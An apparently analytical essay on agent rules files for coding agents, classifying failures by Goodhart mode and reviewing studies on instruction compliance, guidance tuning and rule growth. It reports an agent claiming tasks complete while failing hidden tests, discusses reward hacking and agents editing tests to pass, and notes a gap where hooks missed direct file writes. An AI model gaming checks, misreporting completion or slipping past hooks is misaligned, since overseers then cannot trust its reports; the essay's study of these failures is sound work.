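| Change the model | No stable pattern | More obedient models may do worse | Little gain even in models that comply | Depends on the model's training | Models may choose different rules |
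| Compare actions with the goal | No particular pattern | Actions would suit other cases | Actions resemble good work but add nothing | Actions serve only the check | Actions serve one rule's goal at another's expense |

Scores alone may not separate the regressional and causal modes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that in its experiments the causal mode would behave much like the regressional one, since in both cases the proxy rises by more than the goal. If the log shows that the agent reliably does what the rule asks over many runs, and the hidden score doesn't move, noise is a poor explanation for the failure.

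### A rules file that cost one agent a third of its score

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports an experiment that included a neutral file. Dhuri registered the predictions and deposited the analysis code before running the agents on 24 and 25 October 2026. Four coding agents worked on small web applications for payments, claims, scheduling and access control. Each agent attempted each three-step task once without a file, once with a 278-word rules file and once with a 280-word neutral file. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed at the last step.

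| Agent software and model | Repositories | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-6.1 Sol | 12 | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11–13 | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek | 12 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Gemini CLI's averages cover slightly different sets of repositories because Dhuri's credit ran out. On matched repositories, its score was the same with and without the rules. A second Gemini model also appears in its logs for over half of its steps.

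Codex CLI's loss comes from six of its 12 repositories. The rules file required an idempotency key, a marker that stops a repeated request from acting twice, for any operation that can be retried. It listed webhooks (automatic messages between programs) and payment calls as examples. The file also required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified. The two rules clashed on these tasks, which Dhuri had not planned. According to Codex's messages, it added the key requirement in all six repositories, although the tasks did not include it. The hidden tests never send a key, so many of them failed.

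In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported the task complete while failing more than half of the hidden tests. It had written its own tests, and they passed. Those 11 steps come from only four repositories, because the mistake in the first step carried over into the second and third.

### Applying the tests to Codex's failure

Codex clearly followed the rule about keys. Its messages state the requirement, and the failed tests fit that account. The other three agents put the task ahead of the rule, so we can't tell from their nearly unchanged scores how much following the rule would have hurt their performance.

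The neutral file rules out the explanation that any file of this length would have distracted Codex, but the rules' content could still have had a causal, extremal or adversarial effect. The comparison also doesn't show which rule did the damage, because Dhuri changed the whole file at once. The evidence that the idempotency rule was responsible comes from Codex's messages and from tests that omit the key. Removing only that rule would be a more direct test.

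Noise probably doesn't explain the drop, even though Dhuri ran each combination of agent, repository and file only once. All six of Codex's changed scores fell, which would happen one time in 64 if the file made no difference and gains and losses were equally likely. Codex was chosen as the worst of four agents, and allowing for that raises the chance to about 6%. Noise also doesn't explain why the agent named the same new requirement in all six. The size of the loss is much less certain, with a 95% interval from 11 to 53 points, and in another run the agent might name the requirement in other repositories. Strictly, the regressional mode also requires that someone selected the file for a lucky score, and nothing in Dhuri's account suggests that.

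The extremal reading is that Codex carried a habit from payments into work where nobody had asked for it. An earlier study by Dhuri gives some reason to think the habit was once useful, because a similar page of rules reduced defects in code that models wrote in a single turn, on tasks that included money and idempotency. In the new experiment, the four repositories where Codex scored below half were all outside payments. But Codex also lost four of eight tests in one of its three payments repositories, so the change of field can't be the whole explanation. The rule's wording also covers any operation that can be retried and gives payments only as an example, so Codex applied it as written and arguably stayed within its stated range.

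The causal mode explains why the rules brought no measurable benefit. Dhuri's automatic checkers flagged 31 possible bugs across the three conditions. Dhuri read each flagged line without knowing which condition it came from and judged all 31 to be false alarms, so there were no bugs of those kinds for the rules to prevent. But the causal mode can't explain the drop in Codex's score, because a habit that merely adds nothing would have left the score near 99%.

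Little evidence supports an adversarial reading. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as gaming if developers or users didn't intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation. Codex's key requirement scored badly on the hidden tests, which the agent could not read. It passed the tests Codex wrote, but an honest misreading would have passed them too, since the same model wrote the code and the tests. Codex openly states the new requirement in the message Dhuri prints from one of the failing steps. Codex did not say this went beyond the task, and its claims of completion were too confident, but neither shows an intent to deceive. Ulurmak and Kurban say an adversarial reading loses support when the behaviour disappears under controls for whether the model understood its prompt. Here, that control would be a rules file that makes the priority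 explicit.

A plain conflict between rules explains the most with the fewest assumptions. It explains why three agents followed the task and one followed the key rule, and why there was no loss under the neutral file. Another line in the file may have influenced which rule each agent followed. It was an instruction to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement that was consistent with the task, and not to invent scope. An agent could use the first half to justify adding the key and the second half to justify leaving it out.

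### The hidden tests are a proxy too

Dhuri wrote the hidden tests from the task descriptions, so where a task and the file conflict, the tests follow the task. Dhuri acknowledges that Codex's stricter reading is defensible. In one access-control task, the agent required a key before issuing a new API credential. Without the key, a retried request could issue two credentials, so some reviewers might welcome the requirement, but others would object that it breaks every program that calls the service as the task describes. The score of 67.7% therefore measures agreement with Dhuri's reading of the task, which is closer to an author's goal if the author shares that reading.

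The score is also a poor measure of how much of the code was wrong, because each repository had only 5 to 12 hidden tests at the last step, and one unexpected requirement can make most of them fail. Someone could check how much of the loss came from the key requirement by adding a valid key to the tests' requests and rerunning them on Codex's code, which Dhuri has published. If the pass rate returned to about 99%, the key requirement would account for nearly the whole loss. If it stayed low, the rules file must have caused other faults as well.

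Dhuri alone wrote the rules, tasks and tests, ran the agents and judged the results, and the study is a preprint. The advance registration and public records make many errors easier to find, and the hidden tests did not depend on Dhuri's judgement of each run. But Dhuri arrived at the explanation of Codex's loss after seeing the results, so the registration doesn't cover it. Under the registered rule, the study was inconclusive on whether the file lowered test scores by more than five points. The pooled loss over all four agents was 7.7 points, but only 1.3 without Codex. Dhuri also forgot to specify Codex's model, so it ran on GPT-6.1 Sol instead of the registered GPT-5.6 Sol. The applications had at most 123 lines in their main file, and Dhuri wrote the rules file for the study rather than using one that a team had written for its own project. The study is good evidence that one agent can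 read a rule in a harmful way that others don't, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

### When more than one explanation fits

The conflict and extremal readings of Codex's failure are compatible, because the first describes the choice the agent faced and the second, overextension, explains why following the key rule did harm. Deleting the line about implementing exactly what the task asks could show how much the clash mattered. If Codex still adds keys and loses as much, the overextended rule is enough to cause the failure on its own. If the other three agents start adding keys too, that line had been keeping them from doing so. Narrowing the key rule to payments wouldn't separate the readings, because it would remove both the overextension and most of the clashes.

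Mixed cases are probably common, since an adversarial agent works through the other modes. Manheim and Garrabrant also note that the same mistaken belief about causes can lead to different modes of failure. Suppose an author wrongly believes that writing tests makes an agent's code correct. If the author orders the agent to write tests, the failure is causal. If the author instead compares twenty versions of the guidance and keeps the one whose runs contain the most tests, the failure is regressional or extremal, because the author has selected among runs without forcing the behaviour.

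Allowing several labels for one failure therefore makes sense. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, has six failure categories of its own and counts a failed run once under each one that applies, so its percentages are shares of labels, not of runs. For example, if ten failures are all extremal and five of them are also adversarial, extremal labels make up 10 of the 15 labels, or 67%, even though every failure is extremal. A maintainer who keeps such a tally should also record the number of failures.

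Extra labels make a diagnosis less useful, since people can apply all four to nearly any failure if they don't have to defend them. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest stating in advance which observations would count against a diagnosis. They also distinguish a symptom, an association with selection, the result of an intervention, and a tested account of the mechanism, and allow causal language only for the last two. By this standard, Dhuri's comparison supports the claim that the rules file lowered Codex's score, provided that the result repeats. The claim that the idempotency rule alone was responsible remains a hypothesis until someone tests the file without that rule.

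### Would two people choose the same mode?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how well raters agree when they sort failures by Goodhart mode. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests testing the taxonomy by sorting a large set of examples. If two people did this independently, comparing their results would show how well they agree.

At least one existing label is doubtful. Shin describes the failure as regressional when training rewards a model's text without observing its behaviour. But Manheim and Garrabrant use "regressional" for error that comes from noise, and this training leaves out what the user wants. A model that learns to promise compliance without complying fits the causal mode better, or the adversarial mode if it promises in order to win approval.

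Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree. If two raters each judge 95% of answers compliant, they will agree on 90.5% by chance, so actual agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. *SpecEval* (2025), which asked people whether models' answers complied with written statements of intended behaviour, attributes its low kappas to this effect.

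Studies of related judgements suggest that agreement between raters depends heavily on where the evidence is. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment with planted shortcuts, two model judges labelled whether each run was reward hacking. Their kappa was 0.941 on a task with near-duplicate records, but 0.521 on a task whose data contained no real signal to learn. Both judges labelled 41 runs of the second task as reward hacking, and in all of them the evidence was in how the session unfolded and was not directly visible in the submitted code. Identifying the adversarial mode also often requires reading the session, so raters will probably agree on it less than on whether the agent followed a rule.

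More precise definitions may help less than expected. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) cites psychiatry, which adopted explicit criteria and structured interviews to make diagnoses more consistent. Field trials of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, still found kappas of 0.20 to 0.39 for six diagnoses and below 0.20 for three. The paper's experiment asked four language models what an automatic verifier could check. Kappa between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99 where the answer was clear and 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text. The models agreed more on rules for agents than on regulatory text, though less than on the clear cases, but they also made the same mistakes. When all four said a verifier could check a rule, they were right 83% of the time, compared with 97–99% on the clear cases.

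Using one language model to classify every failure avoids disagreement between labellers but doesn't show that the labels are right. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports using a model judge to sort more than 3,600 failures into other categories, and the judge's labels agreed across runs with a kappa of 0.928. A judge that made the same errors in every run would also score well, so the benchmark's developers compared samples of the labels with human judgement.

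Two careful maintainers would probably agree on what happened in Dhuri's experiment and might still disagree on whether to call it extremal. They can find out how often this happens by labelling the same failures independently before discussing them. Twenty failures give only a rough answer. If the two agree on 14 and would agree on six by chance, kappa is 0.57, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.9. Recording the test results beside the label lets a later reader reconsider it. An entry for Codex might read:

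```
Failure:       Codex requires an idempotency key that the task doesn't mention.
Rule followed: Yes, in at least 6 of 12 repositories. One run each.
Neutral file:  No loss.
Other agents:  Changed by less than 2.5 points.
Label:         Conflicting rules, possibly also extremal.
Still to test: Repeat the runs. Remove the key rule. Send a key in the tests.
```

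## Deciding whether to add, cut or replace guidance

When an agent does poor work despite a rule, the right response may be to add a second rule, shorten the file or use no written rule at all. Adding guidance should have a different effect under each of the four modes, so a maintainer can often see whether more will help by trying two or three amounts.

### What each mode predicts about adding more

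| Mode | What grows | Predicted benefit | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The number of rules kept for their trial scores | Levels off far below the measured gain | The gain shrinks on fresh tasks |
| Extremal | How much the agent does of what a rule asks | Rises, then falls | The agent does far more than the author ever saw |
| Causal | The number of rules that prescribe good habits | Stays flat | Behaviour changes and costs rise |
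| Adversarial | The number of prohibitions | Depends on how strongly something selects for passing the check | False passes continue in new forms |

"More guidance" can mean more rules, longer text, stronger wording or more specific content, and each has a different effect. A new rule creates a new proxy, while a longer explanation of an old rule mostly adds tokens. Stronger wording, such as capital letters, increases the pressure on an existing proxy, which helps if the agent ignores a good rule and hurts if it already overapplies it. More specific content, such as an exact command or file name, can give the agent a fact it lacked. Experiments often vary several of these at once. For example, Zhang and colleagues found a flat result from 0 to 50 rules, but both the number of rules and the length of the text varied.

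### When rules compete for attention

The table leaves out one common loss. A model that receives many instructions at once follows each less reliably, so adding rules to a file can help at first and then hurt, as in the extremal mode, even if every rule is good.

Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, model a context file as a set of rules that share a limited capacity for attention. For a simple version, suppose every rule is worth 1 unit when the agent follows it and costs 0.1 units to load. With n rules in the file, the agent follows each with probability 20/(20 + n), so the file is worth

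20n/(20 + n) − 0.1n.

| Rules in the file | 1 | 10 | 43 | 100 | 180 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules followed, on average | 0.95 | 6.7 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| Net value | 0.85 | 5.7 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 0 | −11.3 |

A maintainer who tests each rule alone will measure a gain of 0.85 every time and may add all 300, ending up worse off than with an empty file. Liu, Yang and Zhao prove more generally that if an agent can follow only a limited number of instructions per session, a file worth keeping can't exceed a certain size, however many good candidates exist. If rules didn't compete for the agent's attention, adding every individually useful rule would be best, as long as the file stayed within any length limit.

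Several recent benchmarks measure this loss. In IFScale, a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 given keywords. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) draws up to 20 instructions at random from a set of 24 covering format, length, content and other categories. Liu, Yang and Zhao re-scored 5,993 of IFScale's published responses and also ran their own experiment. They took 3,200 items from real context files and had a model rewrite most of them as requirements about the words in a response. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 files of different sizes, along with 60 writing tasks.

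| Test | Models | Compliance with fewer instructions | Compliance with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFScale | 24 model configurations | 92–100% at 10 | 7–69% at 500 |
| Instruction stacking | Sonnet, Gemini, GPT-5-mini | About 96% at 1 | 60%, 43% and 20% at 20 |
| Rewritten context files | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 | 27% and 91% at 40 | 5% for both at 3,200 |

In the last experiment, Haiku followed 5.0 relevant instructions and Sonnet followed 23.8 when the file had 200 instructions, the highest number for each model. With all 3,200, they followed 0.6 and 4.0. When Liu, Yang and Zhao subtracted 0.1 units for each instruction of median length, the best files they tested had 5 to 10 instructions for Haiku and 20 to 40 for Sonnet. These ranges depend on the size of the penalty, and the score doesn't measure the quality of the writing.

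None of these losses is a Goodhart effect. The benchmarks measure only whether the model followed its instructions, so they would show the same decline if every instruction were a perfect proxy. When attention is the problem, the session log will show the agent following each rule less often as the file grows. In the extremal mode, the agent keeps following the rule and causes harm by doing so.

Some of the measured decline may also come from conflicts between instructions rather than limits on attention. A random draw of 20 instructions out of 24 probably includes some that are hard to satisfy together. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested models on six Python style rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit 99% of the time when it was the only rule and 20% of the time when there were five others, while Claude 3.5 fell from 97% to 2%. Although these models are old, five extra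 rules hardly seem enough to exhaust their attention, so the other rules may have made lines longer.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoids such interactions by using rules that replace one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, also an old model, could follow 37 or 38 of these rules with 95% accuracy. When every word needed replacing, it could follow only 18 or 19, so accuracy depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are.

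A benchmark that counts only answers with no violations can also give a low score to a model that follows each rule reliably. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, and Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule. Even a model that follows each of 80 independent rules 99% of the time will break at least one in 55% of its answers.

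Typical context files are near the low end of these ranges. Chakrabarti counted a median of 39 instructions per file. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) gives a median of 142 lines, but its sample excludes files shorter than 20 lines. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a distinct drop in nearly all models above 15 constraints, which suggests that a file with 39 instructions could already be too long. But Liu, Yang and Zhao cite two studies of real configuration files, one by Zhang and colleagues, that found no loss of compliance as the files grew. Any one task may involve only some of a file's rules, whereas all the rules in a benchmark usually apply. For a strong model and a file of ordinary length, the number of rules is probably a minor problem. A smaller model like Haiku 4.5 may be able to follow fewer rules.

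### When more specific guidance helped

The best evidence that better guidance can raise an agent's success comes from Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*. They started with a generic file for each of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. It combined a summary of the project's structure with advice such as "reproduce the failure before editing". A language model then improved the file in three to five rounds. In each round it did the following:

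1. It invented ten bug-fixing tasks for the project.
2. It attempted each task in a single response, using the current guidance.
3. It judged each attempt and proposed edits to the guidance.
4. It combined the proposals into at most five edits, which a program applied within a limit of 3,000 characters.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did the tuning and later served as the coding agent. Shepard and Albrecht ran it four times on all 500 benchmark tasks with each kind of guidance, allowing up to 200 steps per task. They counted a patch as usable if it applied cleanly and the tests could run on it.

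| Guidance | Issues resolved | Usable patches | Share of usable patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 41.7% | 61.0% |
| Generic | 28.3% | 50.6% | 56.0% |
| Refined | 33.0% | 56.2% | 58.6% |

The whole gain came from the agent producing usable patches more often. The first column is the product of the last two, and the share of usable patches that were correct stayed near 59%, with no significant differences. Shepard and Albrecht think the refined files helped the agent find the right place to edit. In 31 tasks that the agent solved reliably only with the refined guidance, the issue typically named a public function, but the fault was in an internal module. Projects with predictable layouts, such as Django, had fewer of these tasks than their size would suggest.

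The refined files were tuned on invented tasks, so their gain on the benchmark isn't inflated by picking the files that scored best on it. The gain also appears too large to be run-to-run noise, since the refined files beat the generic ones by 4.7 points, about four times the standard error implied by the variation between runs. But the paper is wrong to claim a significant advantage over generic guidance in every run. In the second run the two scored 30.6% and 30.2%, a difference of two tasks out of 500, which wouldn't be significant under any paired test. All four runs also used the same set of refined files, so they can't show whether a second round of tuning would work as well.

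It is less clear what in the files helped. Of the 104 lines the tuning added, 47% prescribed procedures, 30% described the structure of the code and 23% set standards for the output. The gain could come from facts about the project, from working habits, or from both. The refined files were also 63% longer, and Shepard and Albrecht did not test a neutral file of the same length. They propose removing the lines about file structure to see how much of the gain remains, but have not done this. The tuning used no tools, so a maintainer who copies the method should check that any files named in the resulting guidance exist.

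### The same guidance with fewer steps or another model

Shepard and Albrecht also varied the number of steps the agent could take. Each 200-step figure below is an average of four runs, and each of the other figures comes from one run.

| Guidance | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 27.6% | 23.6% | 25.5% |
| Generic | 21.8% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
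| Refined | 24.2% | 23.4% | 30.8% | 33.0% |

With 50 steps, the agent did worse with the refined guidance than with the generic kind (p = .022), and worse than with no guidance. Shepard and Albrecht suggest that it followed the file's instructions to reproduce and trace the bug, and ran out of steps before it could write a patch. If so, this resembles the extremal mode, because a procedure that helps when the agent has plenty of steps becomes harmful when it has few. The result rests on a single run and needs repeating.

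Changing the model did more damage. Nemotron-3-Nano, a model of similar size, resolved 28.4% of issues without guidance, 24.6% with the generic files, and only 13.2% with the files refined for Qwen. Nemotron often wrote out what it would do instead of issuing commands, and in 172 of the 500 tasks it got stuck repeating a command. When it failed to produce a patch, a last-resort procedure wrote one, and none of these 324 patches solved the issue. The patches Nemotron finished normally were correct about as often as before. Tuning the files with Nemotron itself gave 27.0%, still below its score without guidance. These results again come from one run per condition, but a fall from 142 solved tasks to 66 is far too large to be noise.

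The results may be weak evidence about stronger agents. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B activates only 3 billion parameters at a time, and Shepard and Albrecht limited it to 16,000 tokens of context. Without guidance it produced a usable patch for only 42% of tasks, so guidance could help it a lot just by getting it to produce usable patches more often. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the same benchmark in Chen and colleagues' study, so it must have produced usable patches for at least that share and had less room for this kind of improvement.

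### How rule files grow

Maintainers rarely add guidance as carefully as this. Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file more than triples over its life. Outside large rewrites, each commit adds an average of 4.7 more instructions than it removes. Of the instructions that disappear, 67.2% do so in commits that delete at least three-quarters of a file's instructions. After such a commit, the file starts growing again, faster than before.

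Chakrabarti argues that anyone can easily add a rule, but deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there. The longer an instruction has survived, the less likely the next commit is to delete it, which is consistent with people forgetting why it was added. The same pattern would appear if bad rules were deleted early and good ones remained. Chakrabarti tested a version of that explanation and found that it fit less well, though data on past edits can't show which explanation is right.

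A widely repeated figure about how rules accumulate is wrong. *The AGENTS.md Evidence-Based Authoring Guide* attributes to Cai and colleagues the finding that 77.78% of corrective actions add a new prohibition. In the study's survey, that figure is the share of developers who named correcting the AI's errors among their reasons for changing rules. The study separately classified 504 changes in project histories. Only 32 were corrections, and 22 of those (68.75%) added a rule, which need not be a prohibition. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about half to four-fifths. The guide is right that corrections tend to add rules, but it overstates the evidence.

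Recording the reasons for instructions may slow a prompt's growth. In one of Chakrabarti's simulations, language models maintained a prompt for 51 rounds. Some could attach comments to each instruction, recording the failure that prompted it and whether the fix had worked. The model that carried out the tasks never saw the comments. Prompts with comments ended 1.4% larger than the reference set of instructions, while prompts without them ended 211.3% larger. Both met 44% of the hidden requirements. In a shorter test without comments, Claude Opus 5 let its prompts grow to 6.7 times the reference size and Claude Haiku 4.5 to only 1.7 times, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily keep a shorter prompt.

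The evidence from real projects is weaker. Chakrabarti had a model prune 11 context files using reconstructed comments. The model cut the average file from 111.4 instructions to 92.4, and compliance was 44.2%, compared with 42.1% for the original files. The projects' own rewrites had cut the same files to an average of 27.4 instructions, and compliance was 37.5%. Pruning with reasons did better than a wholesale rewrite, but only slightly better than leaving the files alone.

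### When to add a rule and when to delete one

Anthropic's advice to add a rule when the model repeats a mistake has some theoretical support. Liu, Yang and Zhao weigh the harm of adding a useless rule against the harm of waiting for more evidence. Suppose a real gap in the guidance shows up in one session in ten, and a particular false alarm in one session in a thousand. Over 1,000 sessions, a maintainer who reacts to the first sighting has a 63% chance of adding the useless rule. Requiring two sightings within 50 sessions reduces that to about 5% and delays the useful rule by about ten sessions. Requiring a third would add another ten sessions of delay to remove the last 5%. Waiting for a second sighting is therefore often right, except where one more failure would be serious.

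Liu, Yang and Zhao show that deleting the rules an agent ignores can remove the wrong ones, because whether an agent follows a rule doesn't indicate how valuable the rule is. If an agent ignores a rule that would prevent a serious error, the rule needs to be enforced. A rule that achieves nothing should be deleted, even if the agent follows it faithfully.

Removing one rule at a time to see what changes can also mislead. If two rules cover the same requirement, each will look unnecessary while the other is in force, but deleting both brings back the failure they prevented. Testing every combination is impractical, since 39 rules have about 550 billion subsets. A maintainer can instead remove all the rules on one topic together. If the results don't get worse, the whole group can be deleted. If they do, the maintainer can restore the rules one by one.

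### What an enforced check adds

Some rules work better as software. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns users' corrections into rules and, where possible, into checks that run while the agent works. They first tested the idea with six models on 19 tasks based on preferences developers expressed in real coding sessions.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
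|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with checks | 70.1% |

Cutting the list to the relevant rules made no difference, perhaps because 29 rules are too few to strain a model's attention. Compliance rose by 16 points when checks were added, but that version also stated more precisely when each rule applied, so the checks may not account for the whole increase.

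Zhou and colleagues then tested the full system with simulated users on two benchmarks, using GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5. The violation rate was 23 to 65 points lower than for an agent with no memory of corrections, while task scores changed by between −1.6 and +0.7. The rules can succeed without raising task scores, because a user who asks the agent to clean up temporary files wants the files cleaned up.

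When a rule is only a proxy for something else, enforcing it with a check strengthens selection for the proxy, because the agent can retry until it passes. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) offers relevant advice drawn from contributors to Terminal-Bench. The advice concerns benchmark tasks and rests on experience, but it carries over well. Tests should verify the result and accept every correct way of reaching it, and they should restrict the method only to prevent cheating. One can check whether a test is fair by telling an agent exactly how to do the work. If the agent still fails, the test may be at fault.

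### A procedure for a proposed rule

A maintainer has six main options, each with its own costs.

| Option | When it suits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | The agent lacks a fact or doesn't know a preference | Tokens in every session, and upkeep when the project changes |
| Add a condition | A rule helps in some cases and hurts in others | Longer text, a new boundary, and perhaps lower compliance |
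| Reword | The agent misreads the rule or faces a conflict | New trials, because earlier results apply to the old wording |
| Delete | Results are as good without the rule | The risk that a rare failure returns |
| Replace with a test or linter | A program can recognise a violation | Work to build and maintain it, false alarms, stronger pressure on the proxy |
| Replace with a permission | A single violation would be serious | Blocked legitimate work, and someone's time to grant exceptions |

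The following order puts the cheap steps first:

1. Run the failed task several times without the rule. If the failure doesn't return and wouldn't be serious, write nothing yet.
2. Ask whether software could prevent or detect the failure.
3. If not, find out what the agent lacked. A missing fact calls for a new line, a conflict for a stated priority, and overuse for a condition or a stopping point.
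4. Compare results with and without the change on fresh tasks, using a measure of the goal that the agent can't see.
5. Record why the rule exists and what would justify deleting it, in a place that the agent doesn't load.

The first example is an unusual build command. Suppose a project builds correctly only with `make dist PROFILE=local`, while plain `make` finishes without an error and leaves the old program in place. The agent then tests code it wrote an hour ago. The best remedy is to fix plain `make`, which needs no rule. If other tools depend on its present behaviour, the maintainer can add a line:

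```
- Build with `make dist PROFILE=local`. Plain `make` leaves the old program in place.
```

If success rises sharply with this one sentence, the agent lacked a fact, and further reminders to build carefully won't help. The line adds only a couple of dozen tokens to each session, but someone has to keep it current, because facts about a project change. In the projects that Cai and colleagues studied, there were 37 changes for every 100 original rules on folder structure, compared with 7 for every 100 on performance. A weekly job that runs the command and reports an error would show when the line has gone out of date.

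"Write clean code" fails at the third step because it contains no fact and resolves no conflict. The agent probably tries to write clean code anyway, so the causal mode predicts no change in results. To find out what the author wants, the maintainer can read the last twenty review comments on the agent's work. Suppose eight concern formatting and unused imports, seven concern new functions that duplicate existing ones, and five have nothing in common. A linter can handle the formatting and imports, as Cai and colleagues recommend for style. One line that says where the shared functions are may prevent most of the duplication. The other five comments don't justify a rule. The maintainer can delete "Write clean code" if the reviews are no worse without it. The linter takes time to configure, and an agent can silence it with suppression comments, so the maintainer should count those too.

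The rule "Never edit the tests" is a proxy for having a test suite that means something when it passes. It also forbids necessary edits, such as those required when a task changes what the program should do. Adding an exception, as in Dai and Wang's format, corrects the wording but still relies on the agent to comply. Restoring the existing test files from the main branch before the final run is safer, because the agent's edits to them then can't affect the result. A hook that blocks edits may have gaps. According to the *Authoring Guide*, in mid-2026 Codex ran its hooks only for shell commands, not when the agent wrote a file directly. With either method, a person then has to approve legitimate changes to tests.

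Protecting the files blocks only one shortcut, so the maintainer also needs hidden tests, which take time to write and keep correct. The guidance file should still include the lines about following the specification and reporting a failing test honestly, because file permissions give the agent no guidance on what to do when a test is wrong. If false passes hardly fall after these changes, the maintainer would do better to make the visible tests harder to pass without doing the work than to add another prohibition.
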